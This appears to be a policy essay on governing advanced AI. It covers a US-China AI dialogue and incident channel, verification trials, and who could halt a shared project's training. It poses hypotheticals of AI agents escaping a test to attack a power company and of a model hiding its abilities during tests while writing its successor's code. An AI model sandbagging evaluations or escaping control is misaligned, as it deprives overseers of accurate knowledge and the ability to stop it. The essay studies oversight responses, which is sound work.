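The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on September 25, 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Reuters reported that China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but China said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The governments scheduled their next exchange for no later than November.

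An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, the US government could explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. That would help only if the government knew what had happened, and OpenAI itself was slow to learn what its agents had done. China would also have to believe the explanation. The channel wouldn't give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres or see the logs.

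Technical cooperation could build some of that trust before any treaty. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's underground nuclear tests to try out ways of verifying a treaty they had signed in 1974. Hastings-Woodhouse uses this as a precedent for developing AI verification with rivals. American and Chinese engineers could, for example, try to detect a banned training run on a cluster that contained no secrets. Even a failed trial would help by showing which promises neither side could check.

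### A shared project finds its own model unsafe

Suppose a technician at a shared project discovers that a model the project trained has been hiding its abilities during tests. The project already uses this model to write code for the model's successor.

Under the rules Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, the technician could halt the successor's training at once through a designated colleague. Within an hour, the technician would justify the decision to the internal compliance and risk teams. If those teams took it seriously, the board and a senior government official would hear about it within several more hours. The board could then keep the training stopped, and would need a supermajority to restart it. METR has no comparable power at Anthropic.

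Almost everyone who knew at that point would work for the project or the government behind it. The table below compares what outsiders could learn and do under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who outside would know | Who outside could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Private company with an embedded evaluator | The evaluator, and the public if it publishes | The government, if it finds a suitable law |
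| US project with the seven safety features | Congress, and possibly China | Congress, by law or by cutting off money |
| Allied partnership | Allied governments, if their terms require it | Nobody quickly, though allies could withdraw |
| Either project under international inspection | Inspectors, if they may examine internal use | Nobody quickly, though members could refuse to supply chips |

The public might not learn of a problem for months. If the project came under the Defense Department, the department's inspector general would report to Congress twice a year, and the public would get a version without secret material up to 60 days later. If the problem arose just after one report, the public could wait about eight months to hear of it. China might find out sooner, because Hastings-Woodhouse recommends telling Beijing about a long pause and, ideally, offering evidence of the danger,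 to begin talks on a treaty.

Members of an allied partnership would have to share some information about when training runs start and how long they last, so they would probably notice that a run had stopped but might not know why. If they learned the reason and the United States insisted on restarting, the Netherlands and Taiwan could withhold future equipment and chips, but the existing model would keep running. An international agency would have the same difficulty, and the United States would be among the countries deciding whether to punish the project.

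The danger is greatest if the president and the project's leaders want to continue. A president might dismiss board members who voted to stop, and Congress or a court could respond only if somebody told them. Secrecy can also block a warning from inside. In July 1945, about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman to consider the moral consequences before using the atomic bomb on Japan. They sent it through official channels, but it did not reach him before the bombings.

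Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the project to tell selected members of both parties about every emergency halt and decision to override the board. American law already requires presidents to tell congressional committees about covert operations. Allied testers could have a right to see each safety case and to say publicly that they disagree with it, without revealing technical details. But each additional person who could raise the alarm could also leak the model's secrets, and protecting those secrets is one of the main reasons for having a single project.
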